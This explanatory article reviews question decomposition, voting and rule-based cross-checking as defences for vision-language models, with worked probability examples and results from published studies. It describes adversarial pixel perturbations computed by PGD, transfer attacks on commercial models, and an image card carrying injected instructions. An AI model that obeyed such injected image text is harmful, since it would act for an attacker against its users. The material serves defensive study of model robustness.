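# Question decomposition and cross-checking as defences for vision-language models

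## What are question decomposition and cross-checking, and which failures should they catch?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. In question decomposition, a system asks the VLM several simpler questions about an image, called sub-questions, and works out the answer to the original question from the replies. The model's reply when asked the original question outright is called the direct answer. Cross-checking means comparing the model's answers. If answers that should agree don't, the system has grounds to correct or distrust the direct answer. Researchers first used sub-questions to test whether models gave right answers for the right reasons, then to help models with hard questions, and since 2023 also to defend models against images altered to mislead them.

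### From image to answer

Most of this research uses VLMs with three parts. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. The encoder is often CLIP, a network that was trained to match pictures with captions. A connector converts the vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image vectors, the question and the answer so far. LLaVA, an open model common in these experiments, connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna through a small projection layer. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a different encoder and a more elaborate connector, the Q-former, which extracts information from the image using learned query vectors.

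In these designs the encoder receives only the image, so it produces the same vectors whether the question is about noodles or broth. Sub-questions therefore add variety only on the text side. A simpler question may help the language model avoid a mistake when the encoding is sound, but if the encoding is wrong, every sub-answer relies on the same faulty vectors. This is a common-cause error, a single fault that makes several answers wrong together.

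Two experiments suggest that image attacks do much of their damage at this shared stage. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, altered images to fool the encoder, without using the language model. They then had each VLM caption the images and tested whether each caption could be matched to the right image's descriptions. For InstructBLIP, the share of correct matches fell from 37.8% to 1.9%. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked the encoder and language model together, yet strong random transformations of the image before encoding undid much of the damage. They infer that the vulnerability arises mainly through the visual encoder.

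### Three failures

**Ordinary errors** happen on images that nobody has tampered with. A VLM may misperceive, for example by miscounting or by taking wheat noodles for rice noodles, or it may name an object from habit. *Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) cites earlier work in which VLMs answered "yes" to over 80% of questions about objects that were not in the image. Such mistakes often depend on how a question is worded, so varied sub-questions have some chance of avoiding them. Asking only "is there a…" questions would leave the model prone to the same false "yes" answers.

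**Adversarial perturbations** are small changes to an image's pixels, computed to make a model err, that a person may not notice. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report that perturbations changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming pet breeds from 87.4% to 1.0%. Because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, a model's error rate on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its error rate under attack. Sub-questions can help only if the perturbation leaves some of the relevant answers intact.

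An image can also contain **written instructions**, such as a card next to the bowl that reads "answer no to every question". The encoder may capture the words correctly, and the language model then follows them as though the user had written them. Security taxonomies classify this as prompt injection. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, which lists prompt injection under generative AI and evasion, the family that includes adversarial perturbations, under predictive AI, though a VLM is vulnerable to both. Splitting the question leaves the card in the image, and the main experiments on decomposition as a defence, by Cui and colleagues and in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), used only pixel perturbations.

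### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack on the image is a search for the perturbation δ that does the most damage within a limit:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\,t),\,y\big)$$

The model *f* receives the altered image *x* + δ and the question *t*. The loss *L* grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer *y*. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by at most two steps. Cui and colleagues describe perturbations at 8/255 as almost imperceptible. At a budget of 0.2, or 51/255, some of their attacks left obvious patterns. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces *y* with that answer and minimises the loss.

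Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search method. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds ε. It then repeats these steps, 20 times in Cui and colleagues' milder setting.

White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute these gradients directly. Black-box attackers see only outputs, such as labels or scores. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model they possess and tries the perturbed image on another. For example, Xu and colleagues perturbed images using LLaVA and sent them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

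Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings black-box even though the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, because the attacker does not know what the user does to the image before giving it to the model. The labels are also ambiguous for decomposition, since an attacker may know everything about the VLM and nothing about the sub-questions. A "white-box" result against that attacker is little evidence of how the defence would perform against one who knows both.

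### Rice noodle soup

The prompts that Xu and colleagues publish for PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation) include an example that splits the question "Is this rice noodle soup?" into four sub-questions.

| Sub-question | Form of reply | Reply needed for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Are thin noodle strands visible? | yes or no | yes |
| What noodle texture appears? | translucent, opaque or other | translucent |
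| Is liquid broth present? | yes or no | yes |
| What color are the noodles? | short phrase | none: the rule leaves colour out |

If all three conditions hold, the dish is probably rice noodle soup; otherwise it is not. This rule has little of the redundancy requested in the prompt. One wrong reply among the three turns a correct "yes" into "no", and the colour question cannot correct the error. Two of the conditions are also yes-or-no questions that are met by a "yes", so a model with the yes habit would pass them on almost any dish, and the verdict would depend mostly on texture. Three accurate replies could still lead to a wrong verdict, since mung-bean noodles are translucent too.

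The decomposer writes the sub-questions. In PDA it is a language model that does not receive the image, because Xu and colleagues did not want a perturbation to influence the questions. Yang and colleagues give their decomposer the image so that it can ask about what is in it, but a bad encoding can then cause errors in the decomposer too.

Writing good sub-questions is a skill of its own. *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) judges each sub-question by whether it avoids repetition, is relevant to the original question, and can be answered from the image or common knowledge. In one example, "Is this a soup with rice noodles?" repeats the original question, "What pattern is on the tablecloth?" is irrelevant, and "Which mill ground the flour?" can't be answered from the picture or common knowledge. On 200 complex questions, LLaVA-1.5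 scored 42, 37 and 44 out of 100 on the three criteria, while GPT-4V scored 97, 75 and 85. GPT-4V was also the grader, though the paper reports only a small gap between its scores and people's. Both models are now old, so the criteria are more useful today than the scores.

The answering VLM then responds to each sub-question with the image as input, and an aggregator combines the sub-answers into a result. The aggregator can be a fixed rule like the one for the soup, a vote, or another language model. PDA prompts a language model to consider all the sub-answers and not to depend too much on any one, which is looser than the soup rule.

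Suppose the direct answer was "yes", but the VLM reports visible strands, opaque noodles and broth. The rule gives "no". A system can respond to the conflict in three ways:

- It can return "no" as a corrected answer.
- It can return the original "yes" with a warning. Yang and colleagues produce a flag of this kind, which marks each direct answer as reliable or unreliable.
- It can abstain, that is, decline to answer. Abstention avoids some errors but lowers coverage, the share of questions answered.

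Some defences that use no sub-questions also abstain. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes one that rejects an image classifier's output when the input's visual and textual representations do not match.

Correction requires the strongest evidence, because the system must determine which answer is right. In the soup case, the VLM may have recognised the dish correctly and misjudged the texture. A warning requires only that the answers conflict. If the direct answer and the sub-answers are wrong but consistent with each other, the system triggers none of the three responses.

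### Paraphrase, resampling and chain-of-thought

Several other techniques make a model write more text before it answers, and papers often combine them with decomposition. The example queries below are about the same bowl.

| Technique | What the VLM receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | "Is liquid broth present?" and other simpler questions | the fact in question |
| Paraphrase | "Does this dish look like rice noodle soup?" and other rewordings | the wording |
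| Resampling | the original question, several times | random variation in the output |
| Chain-of-thought | the original question once, with a request to reason in steps | the length and form of a single reply |

Paraphrasing a question can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but every paraphrase requires the same judgement. If a VLM cannot tell rice noodles from wheat noodles, it will probably make the same mistake on five rewordings. Resampling, which researchers usually call self-consistency when a vote follows, exposes an answer that the model gives only some of the time. Neither method produces a separate observation about the broth or the noodle strands.

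Chain-of-thought may mention the broth and the strands, but within one continuous reply. Each step depends on the text before it, so an early misreading of the noodles can affect everything after it. Separate sub-questions prevent errors from spreading this way, provided that the VLM does not see its earlier replies. PDA's decomposition prompt asks for independent questions for this reason. However, in an optional second round, Yang and colleagues show the VLM its earlier sub-questions and answers along with the new ones.

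PDA's standard setting for question answering makes five paraphrases and splits each into three sub-questions, 15 in all. Because the system combines paraphrasing, decomposition and voting, only a comparison that removes one of them at a time can show which caused an improvement.

### From consistency test to defence

Researchers first used sub-questions in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images, largely to test models. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) suspected that models used shortcuts to reach right answers. A model might correctly say that a banana is ripe enough to eat, then call the same banana green. To measure this, they built VQA-Introspect, a dataset of about 238,000 human-written sub-questions. Each is about something visible, such as a colour or an object, that is relevant to a question requiring further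 knowledge or reasoning.

They also checked whether the sub-questions carried enough information. People who saw only the sub-questions and their answers got 89.3% of the original questions right, compared with 52% when they saw neither the sub-questions nor the image. Good sub-answers can therefore often replace the image, and any aggregator that works from text alone relies on this.

The model they tested, Pythia, did less well. When it answered the main question correctly, it got an accompanying sub-question wrong about 28% of the time. The full breakdown covers pairs of one main question and one sub-question:

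| | Sub-answer right | Sub-answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Main answer right** | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| **Main answer wrong** | 17.4% | 12.8% |

When Pythia got exactly one answer of the pair wrong, it was slightly more often the sub-answer. Always trusting the sub-answer would therefore have made the system less accurate. Pythia was a leading system in 2018 and present VLMs are far better, so the proportions will have changed, but a simpler question does not guarantee a more trustworthy answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used the sub-questions for evaluation and training, and their improved model did not need them when answering.

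By 2023 several groups were having language models write sub-questions to aid reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples from that year, IdealGPT and Socratic Questioning. In December 2023 Cui and colleagues proposed a method they called query decomposition to protect against altered images, and the survey *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025) later listed it among defences for VLMs. Cui and colleagues applied it to classification. For each image, they took 20 possible object classes, always including the correct one, and asked LLaVA separately whether each was present, with a short description of the class in the prompt. They then chose the class with the highest confidence.

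On COCO photographs altered by PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 65.3% with decomposition and 48.3% when LLaVA simply named the main object. The comparison favours decomposition, because the plain version had to name the object without a shortlist, while the decomposed version chose among 20 candidates and had descriptions to help. On unaltered images from ImageNet, a larger collection with many more classes, switching to the decomposed version raised accuracy from 28.1% to 90.6%, so much of the gain under attack may also have come from the shortlist and the descriptions.

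## Why might several answers be harder to corrupt than one?

An attacker can change a direct answer with a perturbation that corrupts one reply. If the system asks five questions and takes the majority answer, the perturbation has to corrupt at least three replies within the same budget. Ordinary mistakes also change the majority only when several replies are wrong at once. The amount of protection depends on how the system combines the replies and how often they are wrong together.

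### Majority votes

Suppose a VLM answers *n* yes-or-no questions, with *n* odd, and each answer is right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right when more than half of the answers are right, which happens with probability

$$M_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

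If each of three answers is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The table extends the calculation to fifteen answers, the number of sub-questions in PDA's standard setting, and to answers that are right only 40% of the time, as they might be under a strong attack.

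| Accuracy of each answer | One answer | Three votes | Five votes | Fifteen votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the jury more accurate, with accuracy approaching 100% as the jury grows. Adding voters makes it less accurate if each is right less than half the time, so the best jury is then a single person. The same five-way vote can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary photographs and reduce it on altered ones.

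The 50% threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. When a question is open-ended, wrong replies may be split among several answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. An attacker who steers every reply towards the same wrong answer removes that advantage.

Voting also requires answers that address the same conclusion. Answers to paraphrases of "Is this rice noodle soup?" can be counted together, but an answer to "Is liquid broth present?" can't be added to that count, because a correct "yes" would be true of any soup.

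### Required answers

Some sub-questions must all be answered correctly for the final answer to be right. If each of *k* independent replies is right with probability *p*, all of them are right with probability *p*ᵏ. Three replies that are each 90% accurate are all right only 72.9% of the time, so a direct answer that is 80% accurate would do better, even though each sub-question is easier than the original. Each of the three replies would have to be about 92.8% accurate to match it.

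When the dish really is rice noodle soup, the rice noodle soup rule gives a "yes" only if the model correctly reports strands, a translucent texture and broth. If each reply is independently correct 90% of the time, the rule recognises the soup 72.9% of the time. If an attack reduced the accuracy of each reply to 40%, that would fall to 6.4%.

The rule is more accurate on other dishes. For wheat noodle soup, a false "yes" requires a wrong reply about texture and correct replies about the strands and broth, which happens 8.1% of the time. For fried rice, a false "yes" requires all three replies to be wrong, which happens once in a thousand times. An attacker can therefore cause a false "no" on the real soup by flipping any one of the three replies, but causing a false "yes" on wheat noodle soup requires flipping the texture reply and leaving the other two intact.

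Asking each question several times can compensate for errors in a chain of required conditions if the system votes on each condition before combining them. Suppose the system asks about each of the three conditions five times, with every reply independent and 90% accurate. A vote on each condition is right 99.1% of the time, and all three votes are right 97.5% of the time. If the system instead uses the same number of replies but applies the soup rule to each round of three and then votes on the five verdicts, it recognises the soup only 87.3% of the time.

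They can even reach opposite verdicts from identical replies, as three rounds are enough to show:

| | Strands? | Translucent? | Broth? | Verdict of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Round 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Round 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Applying the rule to the three majorities gives "yes", while a vote on the verdicts gives a unanimous "no". Social choice theorists call this the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. In PDA, a language model weighs the replies without a fixed rule, so the calculations for either procedure are only a rough guide to its accuracy.

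### Errors with a common cause

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these calculations. A simple way to relax it is to suppose that, with probability *c*, all the answers share a single draw and are right or wrong together. Otherwise they are independent, as before. The accuracy of the vote becomes

$$A=c\,p+(1-c)\,M_n(p)$$

With five answers at 80% each and *c* = 0.5, the vote is right 87.1% of the time instead of 94.2%. Ten more answers raise this only to 89.8%. No number of answers can raise it past 90%, because on a tenth of the images all the answers share the same wrong draw.

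Common-cause errors also make agreement less informative. If the five answers are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 99.9% of the time. With *c* = 0.5, it is right only about 85% of the time, so if a system accepted every unanimous answer, about one in seven of those answers would be wrong.

Errors that tend to coincide make a vote less reliable, but they do less harm than independent errors in a chain of required sub-questions, where one wrong reply is enough to spoil the result. Three required replies that are each right 90% of the time are all right about 81% of the time when *c* = 0.5, compared with 72.9% when they are independent.

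There are at least three reasons to expect dependence among a VLM's sub-answers. They share an image encoder, whose faults can affect every sub-answer. They also share a language model, whose bias towards answering "yes" can affect many of them. Finally, some photographs are hard, so sub-questions that are each answered correctly on 80% of images may all fail on the same dark or cluttered 20%.

A shared encoder raises *c*, but not necessarily to 1. Its vectors carry many kinds of information, so a distortion that hides the noodle texture might leave the broth recognisable. Only experiments can show how much an attack on one question spoils the answers to others. Using several VLMs can remove the shared encoder, but the models may still make the same mistakes.

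An attack can lower *p* and raise *c* at the same time, so a value of *c* measured for a VLM on ordinary photographs may not hold under attack.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a voter compares the outputs. They hoped that independent teams would make independent mistakes, and Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

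Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and agreed not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

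Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Sharing a teacher or classroom didn't explain the pattern, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. One explanation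 Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

The experiment used one problem and relatively short programs, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently, and left open whether they are still better than a single program. Supporters of the technique objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

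The independence assumption is harder to justify when failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify it at the reliability life-critical software needs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the subject has recently regained practical interest because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

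Some N-version systems compare outputs without voting. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 flap controller that disconnected after a persistent disagreement. These are cross-checks with abstention, and both depend on a safe fallback.

Sub-answers from one VLM have more opportunity to fail together than the 27 programs did, because they come from the same encoder and language model, while the programs had separate authors and code. However, the programs all solved the same problem, whereas good sub-questions cover different facts, which should make shared failures less likely.

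### Rules that connect the answers

Answers to different sub-questions can constrain each other. A stop sign is red and octagonal, so a model that reports "stop sign" and "rectangle" has made at least one mistake. Such checks can help only if the shape and colour predictors are sometimes right when the sign classifier is wrong.

Gürel, Qi and colleagues built a system of this kind for traffic signs and worked out when it should help (*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). Their method, KEMLP, combines a main classifier with auxiliary predictors for features such as borders and symbols. Rules relate these features to the type of sign, and a rule can treat a feature as necessary or sufficient. For example, a missing octagon counts against "stop sign" if the rule is that all stop signs are octagonal, while an octagon counts in favour if the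 rule is that all octagonal signs are stop signs.

For a yes-or-no decision *o*, such as whether the image shows a stop sign, KEMLP computes a score for each option:

$$\text{score}(o)=b_o+w_*[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j[o\Rightarrow s_j]$$

Here *s*\* is the main classifier's output, and the other *s* terms are the outputs of the auxiliary predictors. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. The *w* terms are learned weights, and *b* is an adjustment for each option. The system picks the option with the higher score. Unlike under the soup rule, no single condition can rule out an option, because breaking a rule only lowers the option's score by that rule's weight.

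The guarantees depend on Gürel and colleagues' strong assumption that the predictors err independently, given the true label and whether the image is altered. An attack may make all the predictors less accurate, but among attacked images with the same true label, one predictor must be no more likely to err when another has erred. A perturbation that corrupts a shared encoding on some of these images but not others would violate this assumption.

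Each auxiliary predictor has a truth rate α, the probability that it supports a conclusion when that conclusion is true, and a false rate φ, the probability that it supports the conclusion when the conclusion is false. For an octagon detector used to infer stop signs, α is the share of stop signs on which it reports an octagon, and φ is the share of other signs on which it reports one. If α exceeds φ on both clean and attacked images, adding predictors helps. This condition has the same role as the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem.

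In a simplified case, the main classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, the two labels are equally common, and there are *n* auxiliary predictors of each kind with identical rates. Gürel and colleagues give a lower bound on accuracy of 1 − exp(−2*n*(α − φ)²). Their proof appears to count *n* random terms where there are 2*n*, and correcting this halves the exponent:

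$$A\ge 1-\exp\!\big(-n(\alpha-\varphi)^2\big)$$

With the correction, accuracy still approaches 100% as *n* grows, so their main conclusion holds. With ten predictors of each kind, α = 80% and φ = 20%, the corrected bound guarantees accuracy of at least 97.3%. With α = 55% and φ = 45%, it guarantees only 9.5%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question.

A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for KEMLP to beat a main classifier of any accuracy. Roughly, the average gap between truth and false rates must exceed a threshold that falls as predictors are added and rises with the main classifier's accuracy. If the main classifier is 80% accurate on both clean and attacked images, and the auxiliary predictors have a truth rate of 80% and a false rate of 20%, the condition first holds at 18 predictors of each kind. Fewer might still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

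Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of sign, using 18 auxiliary models that worked on extracted borders or on the outlines of symbols. PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced the main classifier's accuracy to 43.1%, while KEMLP scored 71.8% on the same images. On 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers, KEMLP raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. It lowered accuracy on clean images from the larger test by about one percentage point.

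Those attacks favoured the defence. Gürel and colleagues computed the "white-box" perturbations against the main classifier alone, because parts of the full system don't allow ordinary gradient calculations. They also trained the rule weights on examples in which they had randomly flipped only the main classifier's output, and reported the best results across several proportions of such examples. Training therefore prepared the system for the kind of failure that the tests produced. The results show that differently built predictors can correct a classifier under attack, which is much easier than defending a system in which every answer depends on one attacked encoder.

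In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied what happens as more predictors come under attack. They trained 25 classifiers for primate species and groups, then connected them with rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape" and "a monkey is not a lemur". To assess robustness, they used certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated size can change a prediction. The table shows how the share of predictions they could certify as correct in one setting varied with the number of randomly chosen classifiers the attacker could perturb.

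| Classifiers under attack | Certified with rules | Certified without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |

The advantage shrinks from 32 percentage points to 8 as the attacker perturbs the inputs of more classifiers. In this setup the remaining classifiers still receive unaltered inputs, whereas a VLM answers all its sub-questions from one altered image.

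In a second task, extracting share prices from financial news, Yang, Zhao and colleagues attacked every predictor by changing the predictors' confidence scores directly. When each score could fall by up to 0.5, the rules raised certified accuracy from 94.7% to 100%. With a limit of 0.9, they raised it from 38.4% to 58.8%. Rules can therefore help even when every answer is under attack, if the attack can change each answer's confidence only by a limited amount. Applying this result to a VLM would require a similar limit on how much an altered image can change each reply.

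Logical rules can detect only contradictions. An attacker who changes "gorilla" to "chimpanzee" may break no rule, since both are great apes.

### Measuring shared errors

To estimate the value of extra questions, researchers need to know how often the answers are wrong on the same image. Suppose each of two replies is wrong on 20 of 100 images. If the errors are independent, both replies should be wrong on about four. If both are wrong on 12, the errors are strongly related. In the mixture model, where *q* is each reply's error rate and *r* is the rate at which both are wrong, the measured dependence is

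$$c=\frac{r-q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

For these numbers, *c* = (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, the value used in the voting example.

Selvaraju and colleagues' figures for Pythia allow a rough check on ordinary images. Pythia got 30.2% of the main answers and 32.5% of the sub-answers wrong. If these errors were independent, both answers would have been wrong in 9.8% of question pairs, but both were wrong in 12.8%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so the errors were only weakly related. These results are for a main question paired with a sub-question, so we can't use them to set *c* for a set of sub-questions put to a current VLM.

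Comparing replies in pairs also doesn't show how often three or more fail together, which matters for a five-way vote. The most useful record is therefore the number of wrong replies on each image. Knight and Leveson published this kind of count for their programs. For required questions, researchers also need the share of images on which every reply is right.

Clean and attacked images need separate error counts. If each answer is wrong on 20% of clean images and 60% of attacked ones, pooling equal numbers of each would make the errors look correlated even if they were independent within each group. The count for attacked images also depends on which answers the attacker tried to change. A perturbation aimed only at the direct answer may leave the sub-answers intact, while a perturbation computed against all the answers is a much harder test of whether they fail together.

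## When do sub-questions make ordinary answers more accurate?

On unaltered images, decomposition raises accuracy if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023) counts both kinds of change in two sizes of BLIP-2, with about 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, neither trained on the task. Each model answered every question directly, then again with a sub-question and its answer in the prompt.

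### Human-written and model-written sub-questions

Khan and colleagues tested how much good sub-questions could help, using about 22,000 questions from VQA-Introspect and the sub-questions and answers people wrote for them. They then removed or scrambled parts of the extra text to see which parts mattered.

| What the prompt added | Accuracy, smaller BLIP-2 | Accuracy, larger BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
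| Nothing | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| Human sub-question, human answer | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Human sub-question, BLIP-2's own answer | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Human sub-question, no answer | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Human sub-question and answer, words scrambled | 84.9% | 86.0% |

BLIP-2's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when it was given human sub-questions with human answers. It rose by about five when BLIP-2 answered those sub-questions itself, and by roughly as much when it was given a sub-question with no answer. On average, then, BLIP-2's own sub-answers added almost nothing beyond the gain from the sub-questions alone. The wording of human sub-questions may itself contain information about the image, since people are more likely to ask whether a banana is yellow when it is.

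With the text scrambled, BLIP-2 still showed more than 60% of the gain, so word choice probably explains a good part of it. Khan and colleagues take the drop after scrambling as evidence that the model was not merely reacting to the words in the prompt.

Most of the benefit disappeared when BLIP-2 wrote the sub-questions itself. The larger version got about 22 in every 100 of these questions wrong when it answered directly. With human-written sub-questions, it corrected about 13 of those errors but changed about 8 right answers to wrong ones. With its own sub-questions, it corrected about 10 and changed about 10 right answers to wrong ones.

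### Rescued and spoiled answers

Model-written sub-questions did worse on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. The larger BLIP-2 answered 53% of them correctly without sub-questions. Adding sub-questions it wrote itself corrected 14% of its wrong answers but made 26% of its right answers wrong. The table applies those two rates to 100 questions.

| Questions that get a second try | Rescued | Spoiled | Right in the end |
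|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| All 100 | 7 | 14 | 46 |
| The 25 with the least confident answers | 3 | 1 | 55 |
| Only the 47 with wrong answers | 7 | 0 | 60 |

Decomposing every question lowers accuracy because more of the original answers are right than wrong, and decomposition makes right answers wrong at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. A real system can't achieve the result in the last row because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. In the third row, 20 of the 25 least confident answers are assumed to be wrong, so a second try on those 25 can correct up to 20 answers and spoil at most 5.

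More generally, suppose that a share *w* of the direct answers in some group is wrong, and that a second try rescues a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy rises when *rw* is greater than *s*(1 − *w*), which means

$$w>\frac{s}{r+s}$$

At the A-OKVQA rates, decomposition improves accuracy only for a group in which more than 65% of the direct answers are wrong. When the larger BLIP-2 uses its own sub-questions on VQA-Introspect, the threshold is about 21%. The model's actual error rate is just above that, so the wrong answers that decomposition corrected and the right ones it spoiled nearly cancelled out.

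Khan and colleagues therefore proposed selective decomposition, which uses the model's confidence to choose the group:

1. The VLM answers the question directly, and the system records the probability that the VLM gives to its answer.
2. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the system returns that answer.
3. Otherwise, the decomposer writes one sub-question.
4. The VLM answers the sub-question from the image.
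5. The VLM answers the original question again with the sub-question and sub-answer in the prompt, and the new answer replaces the old one.

The rule depends on wrong answers tending to have low confidence. A confident mistake never gets a second try.

Khan and colleagues tested decomposers from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, including BLIP-2 itself, and found that larger ones helped mostly by causing fewer errors on questions BLIP-2 had first answered correctly. For each extra billion parameters, the share of right answers that became wrong fell by about 0.7 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers that were corrected rose by only 0.2 points.

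### Gains on eight datasets

Khan and colleagues tested selective decomposition on eight datasets. The table shows the larger BLIP-2 model's direct accuracy, its best gain in percentage points with any of seven decomposers, and the share of questions that got a second try.

| Dataset | Content | Direct accuracy | Best gain | Share decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | photographs, outside knowledge | 53.4% | 1.9 | 25% |
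| OK-VQA | photographs, outside knowledge | 39.8% | 1.7 | 24% |
| VQA-Introspect | photographs, reasoning | 78.9% | 3.8 | 8% |
| Winoground | photographs, matching captions | 46.5% | 22.1 | 99% |
| ArtVQA | paintings | 16.9% | 6.0 | 86% |
| SLAKE | medical images | 22.6% | 10.4 | 42% |
| PathVQA | pathology images | 5.6% | 23.4 | 99% |
| VQA-RAD | radiology images | 5.1% | 26.3 | 99% |

The paper's headline claim of gains above 20% on medical data refers to these absolute differences in percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy on VQA-RAD rose about sixfold, from 5.1% to 31.4%. Only the larger version of BLIP-2 gained more than 20 points, and only on two of the three medical datasets.

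All eight gains are probably overstated, because Khan and colleagues report the result at whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy on the test questions. One of the thresholds leaves almost every answer unchanged, so this procedure would hardly ever show a loss. Someone using the method on new questions would have to choose the threshold in advance.

For the three largest gains, the best threshold gave 99% of the questions a second try, so there was almost no selection. The direct scores on those datasets were also very low. The prompts may help explain both facts, since the second-try prompt contained a worked example that ended in a short answer and the direct prompt had no example. Some of the gain may therefore have come from showing the model what form of answer to give.

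Results from other VLMs support this explanation. The version of Winoground that Khan and colleagues used asks whether a caption describes an image, so guessing "yes" or "no" would be right half the time. OpenFlamingo scored 2.4% when it answered directly, almost certainly because it usually didn't reply "yes" or "no". On VQA-RAD, InstructBLIP scored 32.6% without sub-questions, which was higher than BLIP-2's score with them, and decomposition added at most 1.7 points.

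The Winoground gain is also hard to credit to decomposition because better sub-questions added almost nothing to accuracy. The larger BLIP-2 rose 22 points, from 46.5% to 68.6%, with sub-questions from a language model of 250 million parameters. Many of the sub-questions from small models were gibberish. An 11-billion-parameter language model wrote better ones but raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Khan and colleagues suggest a connection with nonsense prompts, which are apparently random strings of words that can improve a language model's performance.

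The gains of two to four points on the other photograph datasets are a better guide to how much sub-questions helped BLIP-2, though they also depend on the favourable choice of threshold.

### Teaching a model when to decompose

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve both the sub-questions and the decision to use them. They had used their scoring system, SubQuestRater, to rate sub-questions for repetition, relevance and groundedness, and found that several open VLMs wrote poor ones. They then built a small training set, DecoVQA, with 200 complex questions and 200 simple ones. GPT-4V drafted sub-questions for the complex questions, and people removed bad ones and added missing ones. The simple questions came with direct answers only.

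Training on DecoVQA made the sub-questions much better but didn't always improve the answers. Qwen-VL-Chat's sub-question scores on the three criteria rose from 32, 27 and 26 out of 100 to 81, 70 and 77, yet its accuracy on VQA-Introspect fell from 77.8% to 75.9%.

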